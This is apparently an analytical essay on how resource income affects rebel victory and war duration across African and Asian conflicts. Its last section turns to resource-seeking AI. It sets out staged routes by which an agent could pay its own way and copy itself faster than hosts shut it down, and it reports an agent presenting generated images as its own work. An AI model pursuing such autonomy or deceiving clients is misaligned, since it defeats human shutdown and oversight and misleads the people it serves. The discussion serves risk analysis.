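Laurent Kabila is the standard example of a rebel who sold booty futures, the rights to resources he had not yet captured. His alliance, the AFDL, began its war in eastern Zaire in October 1996. On 16 April 1997 it signed an agreement with American Mineral Fields, a small mining company, for copper, cobalt and zinc projects that would need nearly $1 billion of investment. Another company, Tenke Mining, reportedly paid a first instalment of $50 million that spring. Kabila's forces entered the capital, Kinshasa, on 17 May.

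The company planned to invest the $1 billion over many years, so Kabila could not spend it on the war. The April contract came a week after his forces captured Lubumbashi, the chief city of the mining region, and a month after they took Kisangani, the largest city in the north-east. By then, they held more than half of the country. The companies were paying a man who already looked like the next president, as one would expect from the way booty futures are priced.

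Rwanda had done much more to bring him that far. Paul Kagame, then Rwanda's defence minister, told the *Washington Post* in July 1997 that his government had planned the rebellion and that Rwandan officers had led it. Rwanda wanted to break up the camps in Zaire from which the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide were attacking it. Uganda and Angola also sent forces. Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, was dying of cancer, and his soldiers, who had gone unpaid for long periods, mostly looted and fled.

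From the late 1960s, Kabila had led a small rebellion in the mountains beside Lake Tanganyika, and his group lived partly by smuggling gold. It had no foreign army behind it, and although it survived for well over a decade, it never threatened Mobutu. When Kabila later had the support of three foreign armies, he took one of the largest countries in Africa in seven months. The comparison is imperfect because Mobutu's state was also far weaker in 1996 than in the 1970s, but it gives little reason to think that a lack of mineral income had held Kabila back.

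### Sassou-Nguesso and the oil company

Denis Sassou-Nguesso was an unusual rebel. He had ruled Congo-Brazzaville, Zaire's smaller neighbour, from 1979 until he lost an election in 1992, and he kept a private militia called the Cobras. Fighting began in June 1997, weeks before the next election was due, when President Pascal Lissouba's forces surrounded his house. By mid-October, Sassou-Nguesso had taken the capital and the oil port of Pointe-Noire.

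Lissouba accused the French oil company Elf Aquitaine of paying for his rival's war and took it to court in Paris. Elf denied it. The accusation is not far-fetched, because the company had worked with Sassou-Nguesso for years and had reason to expect good terms from him. Ross treats the case as a sale of booty futures, but nobody has produced accounts showing how much money changed hands. Elf also dealt with Lissouba's government, which collected the country's official oil revenue until it fell from power.

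Angola's role is much better documented. The two sides had fought over Brazzaville for four months without either winning. Angolan troops then crossed the border with tanks and air support, and the war ended within days. Angola intervened because it believed Lissouba was helping UNITA and separatists from Cabinda, an Angolan province on Congo's border.

Angola had intervened in Zaire for the same reason a few months earlier, since Mobutu was UNITA's oldest ally in the region. The Angolan government's oil revenue thus helped decide three of these wars. It paid for the army that defeated UNITA and helped put Kabila and Sassou-Nguesso in power.

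### M23 and the coltan of Rubaya

M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo, captured the coltan mines at Rubaya in April 2024. In December, UN experts reported that the group was collecting at least $800,000 a month by taxing the mines and the trade from them. In January and February 2025, it took Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the region.

Loot alone probably does not explain this conquest. At $800,000 a month, it came to less than $10 million a year, which might help to feed and pay several thousand fighters but would cover little of the cost of the weapons that M23 has used. Behalal (2026), in *Violence for Sale*, lists drones, anti-aircraft systems, electronic warfare tools and precision missiles, and attributes them to Rwandan support, which changed the balance of power. UN experts estimated in mid-2024 that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in Congo alongside the group. Rwanda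 has denied supporting it.

M23's strength has followed Rwanda's support more closely than its mineral income, which supports the view that Rwanda's help matters more. The group captured Goma once before, in November 2012, when it had no mines on the scale of Rubaya. Western donors then cut aid to Rwanda, Rwandan support fell away, and the Congolese army and a new UN combat brigade defeated M23 within a year. The brigade also changed the military balance in 2013, so the aid cuts do not fully explain the defeat.

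Loot may still explain the foreign backing. Behalal describes coltan as Rwanda's de facto reward and argues that access to minerals and trade routes appears to drive M23's advances. In a statement carried by allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026), Amnesty International accused both M23 and Rwanda of plundering Congo's gold and coltan. If minerals do motivate Rwanda's support, the taxes that M23 collects at Rubaya are not a full measure of the mines' contribution to the war, because the mines may also bring the group the help of an army it could never have paid for itself.

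The Congolese state has followed a similar course. Its army is weak, and Behalal reports that the government has handed much of the fighting to local militias, Ugandan troops and private companies, many of which also want a share of the minerals. In July 2026, UN experts found that every party in eastern Congo was breaking the peace terms (Mcmakin 2026, *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo*). The next month, the government and M23 agreed on a roadmap for further talks, but the fighting continued (allAfrica 2026, *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree On Roadmap for Peace*). Progress since then has been slight, and the government's first release included only 15 of the 477 prisoners identified in the negotiations (RFI, *des progrès «modestes», le processus de paix de Doha patine*).

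M23 holds cities, taxes people and runs its own administration, but it has not taken the capital or secured a settlement. It is about 1,500 km from Kinshasa. Kabila covered that distance with the help of three foreign armies, and the soldiers he faced seldom fought.

### The Rapid Support Forces and Sudan's gold

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) controlled gold mines years before they rebelled. The force grew out of militias that the government used in Darfur, and its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, took over gold mines at Jebel Amer in 2017 while he still served the state. He built up a business and an army together for years before the RSF went to war with the regular army in April 2023. Few rebel groups have had as much wealth at the start of a war. According to press reports, a UN panel valued the gold produced in RSF-held Darfur in 2024 at about $860 million, which is a measure of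 output rather than profit.

The army has gold as well. Ayin Network's *Sudan's Lead Gold Producer and the UAE* (2026) calls gold the main currency of the war and reports that senior officers partly run the mines in army-held areas. Nearly all the gold from both sides goes to the United Arab Emirates, which the army accuses of arming the RSF. The UAE denies this. allAfrica's *Looted Gold and Gum Arabic Are Bankrolling Sudan's War, UN Warns* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office has found that all the warring parties also profit from gum arabic, a tree resin used in soft drinks.

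Foreign support is similarly divided. *The United Arab Emirates Is Devastating Sudan for Profit* (2026), a campaigning piece from Progressive International, names the UAE, Chad, Ethiopia, Uganda, Kenya and South Sudan as supporters of the RSF, and Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Eritrea as supporters of the army. Many of these governments dispute such claims. But if both sides have gold and foreign sponsors, neither factor can easily explain why one side is ahead.

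At the end of 2026, the army was slightly ahead. It had recaptured the capital, Khartoum, in March 2025, but the RSF had taken el-Fasher, the army's last big base in Darfur, that October. In July 2026, the army pushed the RSF off the 400-kilometre highway between Khartoum and el-Obeid (AFP, *Sudan Army Retakes Highway as Fighting Near El-Obeid Intensifies*, 2026). By 17 November, it was about 60 km from al-Nuhud, an important RSF base in West Kordofan, according to conflict data cited in Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026). Meanwhile, the RSF was making small gains in the south-east. *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026) describes this as an attempt to spread the army too thinly, though the newspaper that published it is based in the UAE.

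Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) came closer to winning in 2023, when they held most of Khartoum, than at any time since. They continued to get money from gold after that, but the army survived the first assault, found weapons abroad and recruited allies. As in Angola, a well-funded rebel force has been fighting a state that did not collapse.

### Loot, collapse and foreign armies

The table compares the seven cases. The figures are estimates of different things, including profit, tax and total output, so they give only a rough idea of which groups were richer.

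| Group | Resource income | Foreign involvement | Condition of the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITA (Angola) | $3.7 billion, 1992–98 (Global Witness) | South Africa and the US until about 1991, then mainly friendly neighbours | Strong, with far more oil money | Defeated in 2002 |
| RUF (Sierra Leone) | $25–125 million a year (UN panel, 2000) | Taylor for the rebels; Nigeria, Guinea and Britain against | Close to collapse | Disarmed by 2002, won no seats |
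| NPFL (Liberia) | $75–100 million a year in the early 1990s (Twaddell; Lidow) | Libya, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire for; Nigerian-led force against | Collapsed in 1990 | Taylor elected in 1997, forced out in 2003 |
| AFDL (Zaire) | $50 million reported from one company in 1997 | Rwanda, Uganda and Angola for | Close to collapse | Took power in seven months |
| Sassou-Nguesso's Cobras (Congo-Brazzaville) | No reliable figure | Angola for | Divided, with rival militias | Took power in four months |
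| M23 (Congo) | $800,000 a month from coltan (UN experts, 2024) | Rwanda for; Uganda and private companies on the government's side | Weak army | Unfinished |
| RSF (Sudan) | Gold output of $860 million in 2024 (UN panel, in press reports) | The UAE accused of arming it; Egypt and others behind the army | Army intact, with its own gold | Unfinished |

The winners were not consistently richer than the losers. UNITA was probably the richest of the five groups whose wars are over, and it lost. Kabila, who won, may well have been one of the poorest until the last weeks of his war. Both rebels who took a capital by force had the support of a foreign army and faced no sizeable foreign army.

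Loot explains how long rebels kept fighting better than it explains whether they won. Diamonds let UNITA fight for a decade after its Cold War sponsors had gone, and timber and iron let Taylor fight for seven years against a regional force he could not beat. The RUF lost its main diamond fields in 1995, later regained them and rebuilt. None of these groups could have continued in the same way on donations from villagers.

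Taylor's case shows that a group that cannot win can sometimes outlast the patience of the foreign troops opposing it, then negotiate or run for office from a position of strength. Savimbi had a similar chance in 1992, when he had a large army and about 40% of the first-round vote, but he refused to accept the result. Diamond money made that refusal possible, and so may have deprived him of his best chance of a share of power.

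The effects of foreign backing and resource money are hard to separate. A backer may come for the minerals, as Rwanda is accused of doing in Congo, or a company may lend a rebel money because foreign troops have made his victory likely. Angola's two interventions in 1997 are more informative, because Angola already had plenty of oil and its main aim was to cut off UNITA. It would probably have sent its army whether or not the rebels had anything to sell.

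The effects of state collapse and foreign intervention are also hard to separate. Zaire's army fled from Rwandan troops, but we don't know whether it would have fled from Kabila's recruits alone. Sierra Leone suggests that state collapse is not enough for rebels to win, since the RUF faced an equally weak state and lost to the outsiders who defended it. But in Liberia in 1990, rebels with modest foreign help overran almost the whole country within six months, before any outsiders arrived to stop them.

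These comparisons are weak evidence because there are so few cases. Leaving out the two unfinished wars, there are three winners and two losers. Suppose that some factor unrelated to victory, such as a foreign army, was present in three of the five cases. There are ten ways to pick three cases from five, so the factor would match the three winners exactly one time in ten by chance. Researchers usually require a probability of one in twenty or less, so even a perfect match would not meet their standard. The actual match is worse, because only two of the three winners had a foreign army fighting for them when they took power. Chance would put both of those cases among the winners three times in ten.

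Five cases are also too few to test several explanations together. All five are in Africa, four of the wars overlapped in time, and three involved the same Angolan army. The cases are famous because people already thought that resources mattered in them, so a sample chosen in that way cannot include rebels who won without resource money, such as the Eritrean and Tigrayan fighters who captured Asmara and Addis Ababa in May 1991. They had no diamonds, drugs or oil to sell, but the Soviet Union had recently stopped arming the Ethiopian government they were fighting.

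## What happens when the income is cut off or its price changes

A sudden change in a rebel group's income is a better test of the effect of money than a comparison of rich and poor groups, because the group and its surroundings stay much the same. The test works best when something outside the war causes the change. For example, a large harvest in Brazil can lower the price of Colombian coffee, and Colombia's war doesn't affect that harvest.

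### Why a higher price can increase or reduce violence

A higher price makes a mine or plantation more worth seizing or taxing, which economists call the rapacity effect. It can also raise wages, so workers give up more by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect).

The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó showed that the balance between the two depends on how much labour an industry uses. Suppose 20,000 coffee workers in a region share $60 million a year, while an oilfield there produces $40 million and employs almost nobody. An armed group of 800 takes 2% of the region's total income and divides it equally.

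| | Yearly income of a coffee worker | Yearly income of a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Coffee price halves | $1,500 | $1,750 |
| Coffee price doubles | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Oil price doubles | $3,000 | $3,500 |

At the starting prices, growing coffee pays better than fighting. If coffee becomes cheaper or oil becomes more expensive, fighting pays better, and the group can recruit until the loot per fighter falls to the level of wages. A higher coffee price gives the group more to steal, but it raises wages by more.

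### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas tested these predictions in Colombia in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2008, revised 2013). The revised version covers more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They tested whether violence changed more in places that produced a lot of a commodity when its world price changed. Because the study compares each municipality with itself over time, permanent differences between municipalities, such as mountainous terrain, cannot explain the results.

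The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003 because production rose abroad, in Brazil and Vietnam, as Dube and Vargas explain in *Resource Curse in Reverse*. In the average coffee-growing municipality, the fall led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more deaths than in places without coffee. The paper's 2008 version had put all four increases at between 4% and 8%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

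Wages and working hours also fell more in the coffee areas, as the opportunity cost explanation predicts. Satellite images showed no extra coca in these areas, which counts against another possible explanation, that ruined coffee farmers planted coca, which then attracted armed groups.

Oil had the opposite effect. The 137% rise in its price between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities by 14%. It also brought local governments more royalties and led armed groups to kidnap more politicians. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns handed a paramilitary group more than half of their budgets.

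The oil result is only indirect evidence about rebels, because it concerns paramilitaries, right-wing groups that often worked with the army against the guerrillas. It shows that armed groups respond to money, but not that oil income strengthened the rebellion. The coffee result does concern rebels, and it suggests that a loss of income does not always weaken a rebellion. When coffee prices fell, guerrillas had less to extort from growers but attacked more often, probably because recruits had become easier to find.

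### Mines and diamonds in Africa

In *This mine is mine!* (2017), Berman, Couttenier and colleagues divided Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and followed them from 1997 to 2010. As world mineral prices changed, they compared squares with mines to squares without mines in the same country and year. When the price of a square's main mineral slightly more than doubled, the chance of at least one violent event there that year rose from 16.9% to 22.5%.

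They estimate that rising mineral prices caused between 14% and 24% of the violence in the average African country with mines. This average gives Mauritania, which had very few violent events, as much weight as Congo. For the continent as a whole, they put the share at only 3.5–7.7%.

The events they counted include riots, protests and attacks on civilians as well as battles. The same price increase raised the chance of a battle by only about one percentage point, and by almost nothing in one of the main versions of their analysis. Most of the extra violence near mines may therefore have had little to do with rebel finance.

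Berman and colleagues also found that when prices rose for minerals from a rebel group's ethnic homeland, the group became more likely to fight, including outside that homeland. Using records of who won individual battles, they estimated that a group's fighting elsewhere tripled after it captured a mining area.

The tripling is the clearest sign in these studies that income from a resource site pays for a wider war. But a group that has just captured a mine may be winning for other reasons, such as new weapons, and would have spread its fighting anyway. The estimate also relies on fairly few battles. The homeland test avoids the problem of groups that were already winning, since rebels do not set world prices, but nobody knows how much of the mining income in a homeland reaches the group that claims to represent it.

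Most data on mines leave out people who dig by hand. Rigterink avoided this problem by using her geological predictions of where diamonds occur, and tracked how violence in Africa changed with the world diamond price from 2004 to 2015. A higher price reduced violence in countries likely to have river-bed diamonds, but increased it in the diamond areas themselves.

Both effects in the Dal Bó model could apply here. Hand-digging employs perhaps 500,000 people in Sierra Leone and 700,000 in Congo, and they spend their earnings well beyond the diamond fields. A higher diamond price therefore makes fighting less attractive across the country, but gives those who still fight more reason to fight near the diamonds. Rigterink's data begin after the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended, so they do not show how prices affected the best-known diamond wars.

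### What 46 natural experiments have in common

For *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that used changes in world prices to estimate effects on conflict. They converted 88 estimates from 37 of these studies to a common scale, the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation.

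The effects look tiny because violence is rare in most places and months, which makes its standard deviation large relative to its average. If violence occurs in 1% of district-months, the standard deviation is about 0.1, or ten times the average. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations would then raise violence by about 10%. The last column of the table uses this hypothetical 1% rate.

| Commodity | Estimates | Effect in standard deviations | Rough change in violence |
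|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | 21% less |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | 10% more |
| Hand-dug minerals | 16 | +0.004 | 4% more |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | No change |

Averaged over all types of commodity, the effect was close to zero, because the separate effects cancel out.

The oil estimate is the most consistent. The estimate for farm products shrinks to −0.009 and becomes statistically insignificant if the model allows the true effect to differ between studies. The effect probably does differ, because farms vary in how much labour they use. One study found that higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit. The null result for commercial mines conflicts with Berman and colleagues' finding, but four estimates are too few to show which is right.

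For lootable minerals, the effect is positive but small, as one would expect if the extra money for armed groups slightly outweighed the extra work for miners.

All these studies measure whether conflict starts, whether it is present or how intense it is. None of those outcomes shows who is winning, since a losing group can also increase its attacks. The evidence on duration is thinner and contradictory. *High-value natural resources, development, and conflict* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2012) reports that a lasting 10% price rise lengthens a war by 12% where commodity exports equal 30% of GDP. But Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that rising export prices led to slightly shorter and less deadly wars. National export prices affect government revenue and workers' wages as well as rebel income, so neither result isolates the effect of rebel income.

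### Diamond sanctions and the Kimberley Process

Sanctions can target rebel income more precisely than a change in world prices can. In June 1998, the UN Security Council banned imports of Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate, to cut off UNITA's income. It imposed a similar rule on Sierra Leone in July 2000 and banned imports of all rough diamonds from Liberia in 2001.

Few governments enforced the ban on UNITA's diamonds until March 2000, when a UN panel publicly named the heads of state who had helped the group. Le Billon (2009), in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, reports that UNITA then lost logistical and diplomatic support. The army had already taken UNITA's main strongholds, so sanctions may have sped up the group's defeat but did not turn the war against it.

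Le Billon also compared sanctions, revenue-sharing deals and foreign military intervention in 26 conflicts between 1989 and 2006. The UN imposed commodity sanctions in only seven, and they often failed to stop the trade. Where they did stop it, lasting peace followed more often than after successful revenue-sharing or intervention. Le Billon does not claim that the sanctions caused the peace, and there are too few cases to show that they did. Sanctions may work best against groups that have already lost foreign support, and such groups are also easier to defeat.

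The Kimberley Process was an attempt to make diamond sanctions permanent and worldwide. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners agreed on it in 2002, and it took effect in January 2003. Each shipment of rough diamonds that crosses a border must travel in a sealed container with a government certificate, and members may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

Rigterink notes that the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers only rough stones that rebels use to pay for war against legitimate governments. When Zimbabwe's army killed about 200 diggers in the Marange diamond fields in 2008, the definition did not apply, because the killers worked for the state. Smugglers can also carry stones into a neighbouring country and sell them as local production. Once that country issues a certificate, a buyer has no practical way to tell where the stones came from.

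Members can change the definition only by consensus. They failed to agree on a wider one in November 2025, so the old definition was still in force when India took over as chair in January 2026.

Binzel, Fehr and Link, in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, find that the Kimberley diamond certification scheme permanently reduced armed conflict in Africa. They compare small areas where river-bed diamonds are likely with areas where they are not, before and after 2002. But the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola ended in early 2002, months before the certificates existed, so violence in the diamond fields would have fallen after 2002 even without the scheme. The comparison accounts for this only if the end of those wars reduced violence just as much in areas without diamonds, which is doubtful because the diamond fields had been among the main places worth fighting over.

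Rigterink's results suggest a limit to what the scheme achieved. Her data begin after it took effect, and higher prices still led to more violence near river-bed diamonds. Armed groups could evidently still sell the stones, or expected to.

### The American rule on conflict minerals

In July 2010, the US Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act to cut off the money that armed groups in eastern Congo earned from tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. It required companies listed on American stock exchanges to check whether their products contained these metals from Congo or its neighbours, and report what they found. For many buyers the simplest way to comply was to stop buying from the region, although the law did not ban the trade. Congo's government also suspended hand-mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011.

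Many miners lost their jobs, and violence increased. The economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law passed, and that battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. The law also covered gold, but smugglers could hide it so easily that the trade continued much as before.

Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis to later years in a 2018 study. They found that in districts with an average number of gold mines, the law had increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and riots by 28% from pre-law levels.

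The increase in looting makes sense if armed groups had been living off taxes on miners. A group that expects to tax a mine next month has a reason to keep bandits away and leave the miners enough to keep working. Once the buyers disappear, the group loses that reason, and robbing people may become its best source of income. The law also reduced what young men could earn from mining, so it worked much like the fall in coffee prices in Colombia.

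Other events make the size of the effect uncertain. The M23 rebellion began in eastern Congo in 2012, while buyers were still adjusting to the law. The government's suspension of mining also overlapped with the law's first months. Berman and colleagues found some evidence that earlier transparency and traceability schemes in Africa reduced the risk of conflict. Their data stop in 2010 and do not cover this law, but their findings suggest that tracing minerals may do less harm when buyers keep buying.

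### Destroying drug crops

Governments cannot certify cocaine, so they usually try to destroy the coca crop. From the 1990s until 2015, Colombia sprayed coca fields with weedkiller from planes, with American support. In 2006 it promised Ecuador not to spray within 10 km of their border. Daniel Mejía, Pascual Restrepo and Sandra Rozo compared fields just inside that strip with fields just outside it, and found that spraying one more hectare reduced coca cultivation by only 0.02 to 0.03 hectares. The effect was small mostly because farmers replanted or moved.

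Eradication makes the crop scarcer and raises its price, so it reduces rebel income only if the price rises too little to make up for the smaller harvest. If spraying destroys 20% of the harvest and the price of the rest rises by 30%, the harvest is worth 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as much as before, and a group that takes a 10% levy earns 4% more. If the harvest falls by half and the price rises by 50%, the group loses a quarter of its income.

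Enforcement that reduces drug income in one war zone can also increase it in another by moving the crop. In the mid-1990s, Peru's air force began to intercept the planes that carried coca paste to Colombia, and growers in Colombia planted more coca to replace the lost supply. Angrist and Kugler (2008), in *Rural windfall or a new resource curse?*, found that violent deaths then rose more in Colombia's coca-growing regions than elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that a lootable crop increases violence, because Colombian rebels had no part in Peru's decision.

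Eradication can also win rebels support among the farmers whose crops the government destroys. In Peru, Shining Path guerrillas gained much of their support by protecting coca growers from the police. In 1989, the general in charge of the Upper Huallaga Valley stopped treating the growers as enemies, and many of them turned against the guerrillas.

The Taliban achieved a far larger reduction when they ruled most of Afghanistan. They banned poppy growing in July 2000, and the next harvest was more than 90% smaller. They could do this because they controlled the villages where poppies grew. A government fighting drug-funded rebels usually lacks that control in the areas where the rebels' drug crops grow.

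### The Khmer Rouge and the Thai border

Cambodia is one of the few cases where a neighbour closed the main route for a rebel group's exports and the group fell apart soon afterwards. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement whose rule had killed well over a million people, lost power to a Vietnamese invasion in 1979 and retreated to the Thai border. Chinese weapons allowed it to keep fighting through the 1980s. China stopped supplying them around the time of the 1991 peace agreement, which the Khmer Rouge signed and then refused to carry out.

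The Khmer Rouge controlled forests along Cambodia's border with Thailand and the gem mines around Pailin. Thai companies paid the group for permission to mine rubies and sapphires and to cut timber, which they hauled into Thailand. Global Witness estimated that timber alone earned the Khmer Rouge $10–20 million a month in the mid-1990s.

Cambodia's transitional authorities declared a ban on log exports in late 1992, and the UN Security Council backed it, but the trade continued. Le Billon points out that a cargo's bulk matters little when officials on both sides of a border cooperate with the smugglers.

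In May 1995, Thailand closed the border to logs after Global Witness had documented the trade and the US Congress had threatened to withhold aid from countries whose armies worked with the Khmer Rouge. Early in 1996, Cambodia's two prime ministers secretly authorised Thai companies to export more than a million cubic metres of logs, much of it from Khmer Rouge areas. The deal could have earned the rebels at least $35 million, but it collapsed after Global Witness exposed it and foreign donors objected.

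The Khmer Rouge split in August 1996. Ieng Sary, one of its founders, broke with its leader, Pol Pot, and took the commanders of Pailin and nearby Malai and several thousand fighters with him. The government pardoned him, made his soldiers part of the national army, and let his group keep running Pailin and its trade. Pol Pot's remaining forces held out around Anlong Veng in the north, where they turned on one another. He died in April 1998, and the government had the last important commander in custody by March 1999.

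Lost timber income probably helped cause the Khmer Rouge split. The quarrel was partly about money. Khmer Rouge radio accused Ieng Sary of stealing millions of dollars from the movement, and Pol Pot's side had tried to take property and trade away from the western commanders. A leadership short of money has more reason to demand a larger share from its richest units, which gives those units more reason to leave.

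But the border closure cannot explain the collapse by itself. The split came 15 months later, and the government said that thousands of ordinary fighters had accepted an amnesty before Thailand closed the border. The Khmer Rouge had also lost its main foreign backer and had no realistic prospect of returning to power. Military defeat was not the cause, at least in Pailin, because the army had captured the town in March 1994 and lost it within weeks.

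The richest units defected first, and those at Anlong Veng, who had less to sell, fought on longest. This also contradicts the simplest account, in which fighters give up when the money runs out. Ieng Sary's commanders made peace to keep their income. In his summary of the thirteen wars that Ross studied, Le Billon mentions two in which rebel groups went over to the government partly for this reason. Cutting off the income worked in combination with a way to get it back. The Thai closure made the offer more attractive, because gems and timber were now worth more to someone who could export them legally.

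### Which groups can replace lost income

How much a rebel group loses when an income is cut off depends on what else it could earn. Suppose two groups each earn $10 million a year from diamonds. One smuggles them through a network of drivers, bribed border guards and foreign buyers. If diamonds become unsellable, it can use the same network to smuggle gold, drugs or cigarettes and earn perhaps $7 million, losing $3 million. The other taxes a single diamond field. Its guards and knowledge of the field are useless elsewhere. If it can raise only $1 million from roadblocks, it loses $9 million.

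This would help explain why wars last longer when rebels smuggle, although the data do not clearly show that extortion prolongs them less. It also means that controlling one commodity works best where the group has nothing else to sell. In eastern Congo, there was gold close to the tin and coltan mines, so armed groups could switch to it. The Khmer Rouge depended on gems and timber, both exported through Thailand, and could not take its timber out across another border.

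Rulers also switch to other sources of income. After the UN banned Liberian diamonds in 2001, Charles Taylor, by then president, relied more on revenue from logging companies. The Security Council did not ban Liberian timber until July 2003, when rebels were about to force him out. Le Billon credits the sanctions with gradually eroding Liberia's support for the RUF, but the RUF's war in Sierra Leone had ended more than a year before the timber ban.

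### When cutting the money prolongs a war

Macartan Humphreys warned that measures against rebel income can lengthen a war if they make the two sides more equal. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of ending each year when the sides are equally strong, 10% when one side is twice as strong as the other, and 20% when it is four times as strong. Sanctions that halve the strength of rebels who began with half the government's strength would then cut the war's average length from ten years to five. If the rebels began twice as strong as the government, the same sanctions would raise the average from ten years to twenty.

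The argument is sound, but it applies to a minority of wars. Most rebels are weaker than the government, so taking money from them makes the sides less equal. But the exceptions are easy to miss during a war, because a rebel group can go from weak to dominant within months, as Taylor's did in 1990.

Sanctions that cover a whole country carry a greater risk of prolonging the war. A ban on all its diamonds or oil may take more income from the government than from the rebels, which could delay the end of the war if the government is the stronger side. Angola's certificates avoided this by letting the government keep selling diamonds. The Kimberley Process allows every member government to do the same, because its definition of conflict diamonds excludes stones that pay for a recognised government's war. The scheme should help a government win sooner if it is the stronger side, but it could keep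 a weaker government in power and prolong the war.

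## What the evidence implies for an AI that seeks resources

Some AI researchers worry that a capable AI system would try to gather money and computing power whatever its final goal was. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims. In the standard example, a system built only to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire steel, money and computers.

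This argument treats the motive for seeking resources as nearly universal. The economists who modelled rebellion as an industry made a similar assumption about greed, and concluded that wars break out wherever the opportunity is unusually good. The assumption is open to dispute for AI too, since a system with a limited task needs few resources and may get itself shut down by taking more. However common the motive is, the danger also depends on feasibility: what resources an AI could get, whether it could keep them, and what it could do with them.

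### Agents that pay their own way

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or using websites, instead of only answering questions. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent could come to support itself without human help, in four stages:

1. A human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computers and money, and can stop it by closing the program.
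2. The agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still runs on one host, which can switch it off.
3. The agent rents new machines and copies itself onto them, so closing one copy no longer stops the rest.
4. The agent also changes its own tools and strategies when platforms change their rules or an income source dries up.

To reach the second stage, an agent's expected revenue has to cover the costs of running the model, outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. To stay at the third, it has to start new copies faster than people shut them down. Suppose an agent has 100 copies, and each month it adds 30% more while hosts shut down 20%. After a year it would have about 314 copies, but only about 28 if hosts shut down 40% a month.

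*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on work by the AI-testing organisation METR, calls the same threat autonomous replication. It adds that copies earning more or hiding better would gradually replace the others. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-supporting agent exists yet, but expect one in the near term.

### What agents can earn

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Its 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The best agent completed 2.5% of them when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newsletter Import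 AI (2026) gives 16.1% and dates the rise to July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

A high score does not guarantee a profit, because an agent pays for computing whether or not the client accepts the work. The projects have a median price of $200, according to Scale AI, which helped create the index. Their average price is about $583. The table shows what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid the human price for each acceptable project.

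| Share of projects completed | Earnings per attempt at the median price | Earnings per attempt at the average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $5 | $15 |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | $32 | $92 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $83 | $241 |

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At that cost and the average project price, an agent breaks even if it completes 26% of projects. Fable 5.2 reaches that rate, but Fable 5 did not. At the median price, an agent would need to complete 75%. The average is the better guide if agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects, and the median is closer if they succeed mainly on cheap ones. Most projects did not reach the $150 limit, so actual costs were lower.

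An agent that chose its own jobs could do better than these figures suggest by taking only work it does well. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field. An agent might also deceive some clients. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a picture from an image generator as if it showed the agent's own 3D model. Human judges could catch this by opening the project file, but a busy client might not check.

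Other features of the market would reduce its income. The index gives agents a clear brief and all the files they need, and Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such self-contained tasks do not imply that agents can do a whole job. The "dollars earned" on Scale Labs' leaderboard are the prices of human work on the projects that agents complete successfully, and nobody pays the agents this money. If one agent can do a $200 project for $50 of computing, so can thousands of others that people run legally, and competition should push the price down towards $50.

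AI agents can already earn small sums. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that runs a social media account and holds cryptocurrency. But most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a novelty coin, so one change in a platform's rules can cut off their income. Crime may pay better, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trained to maximise revenue could turn to fraud even if its developer never intended it.

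### An agent that took computing power unasked

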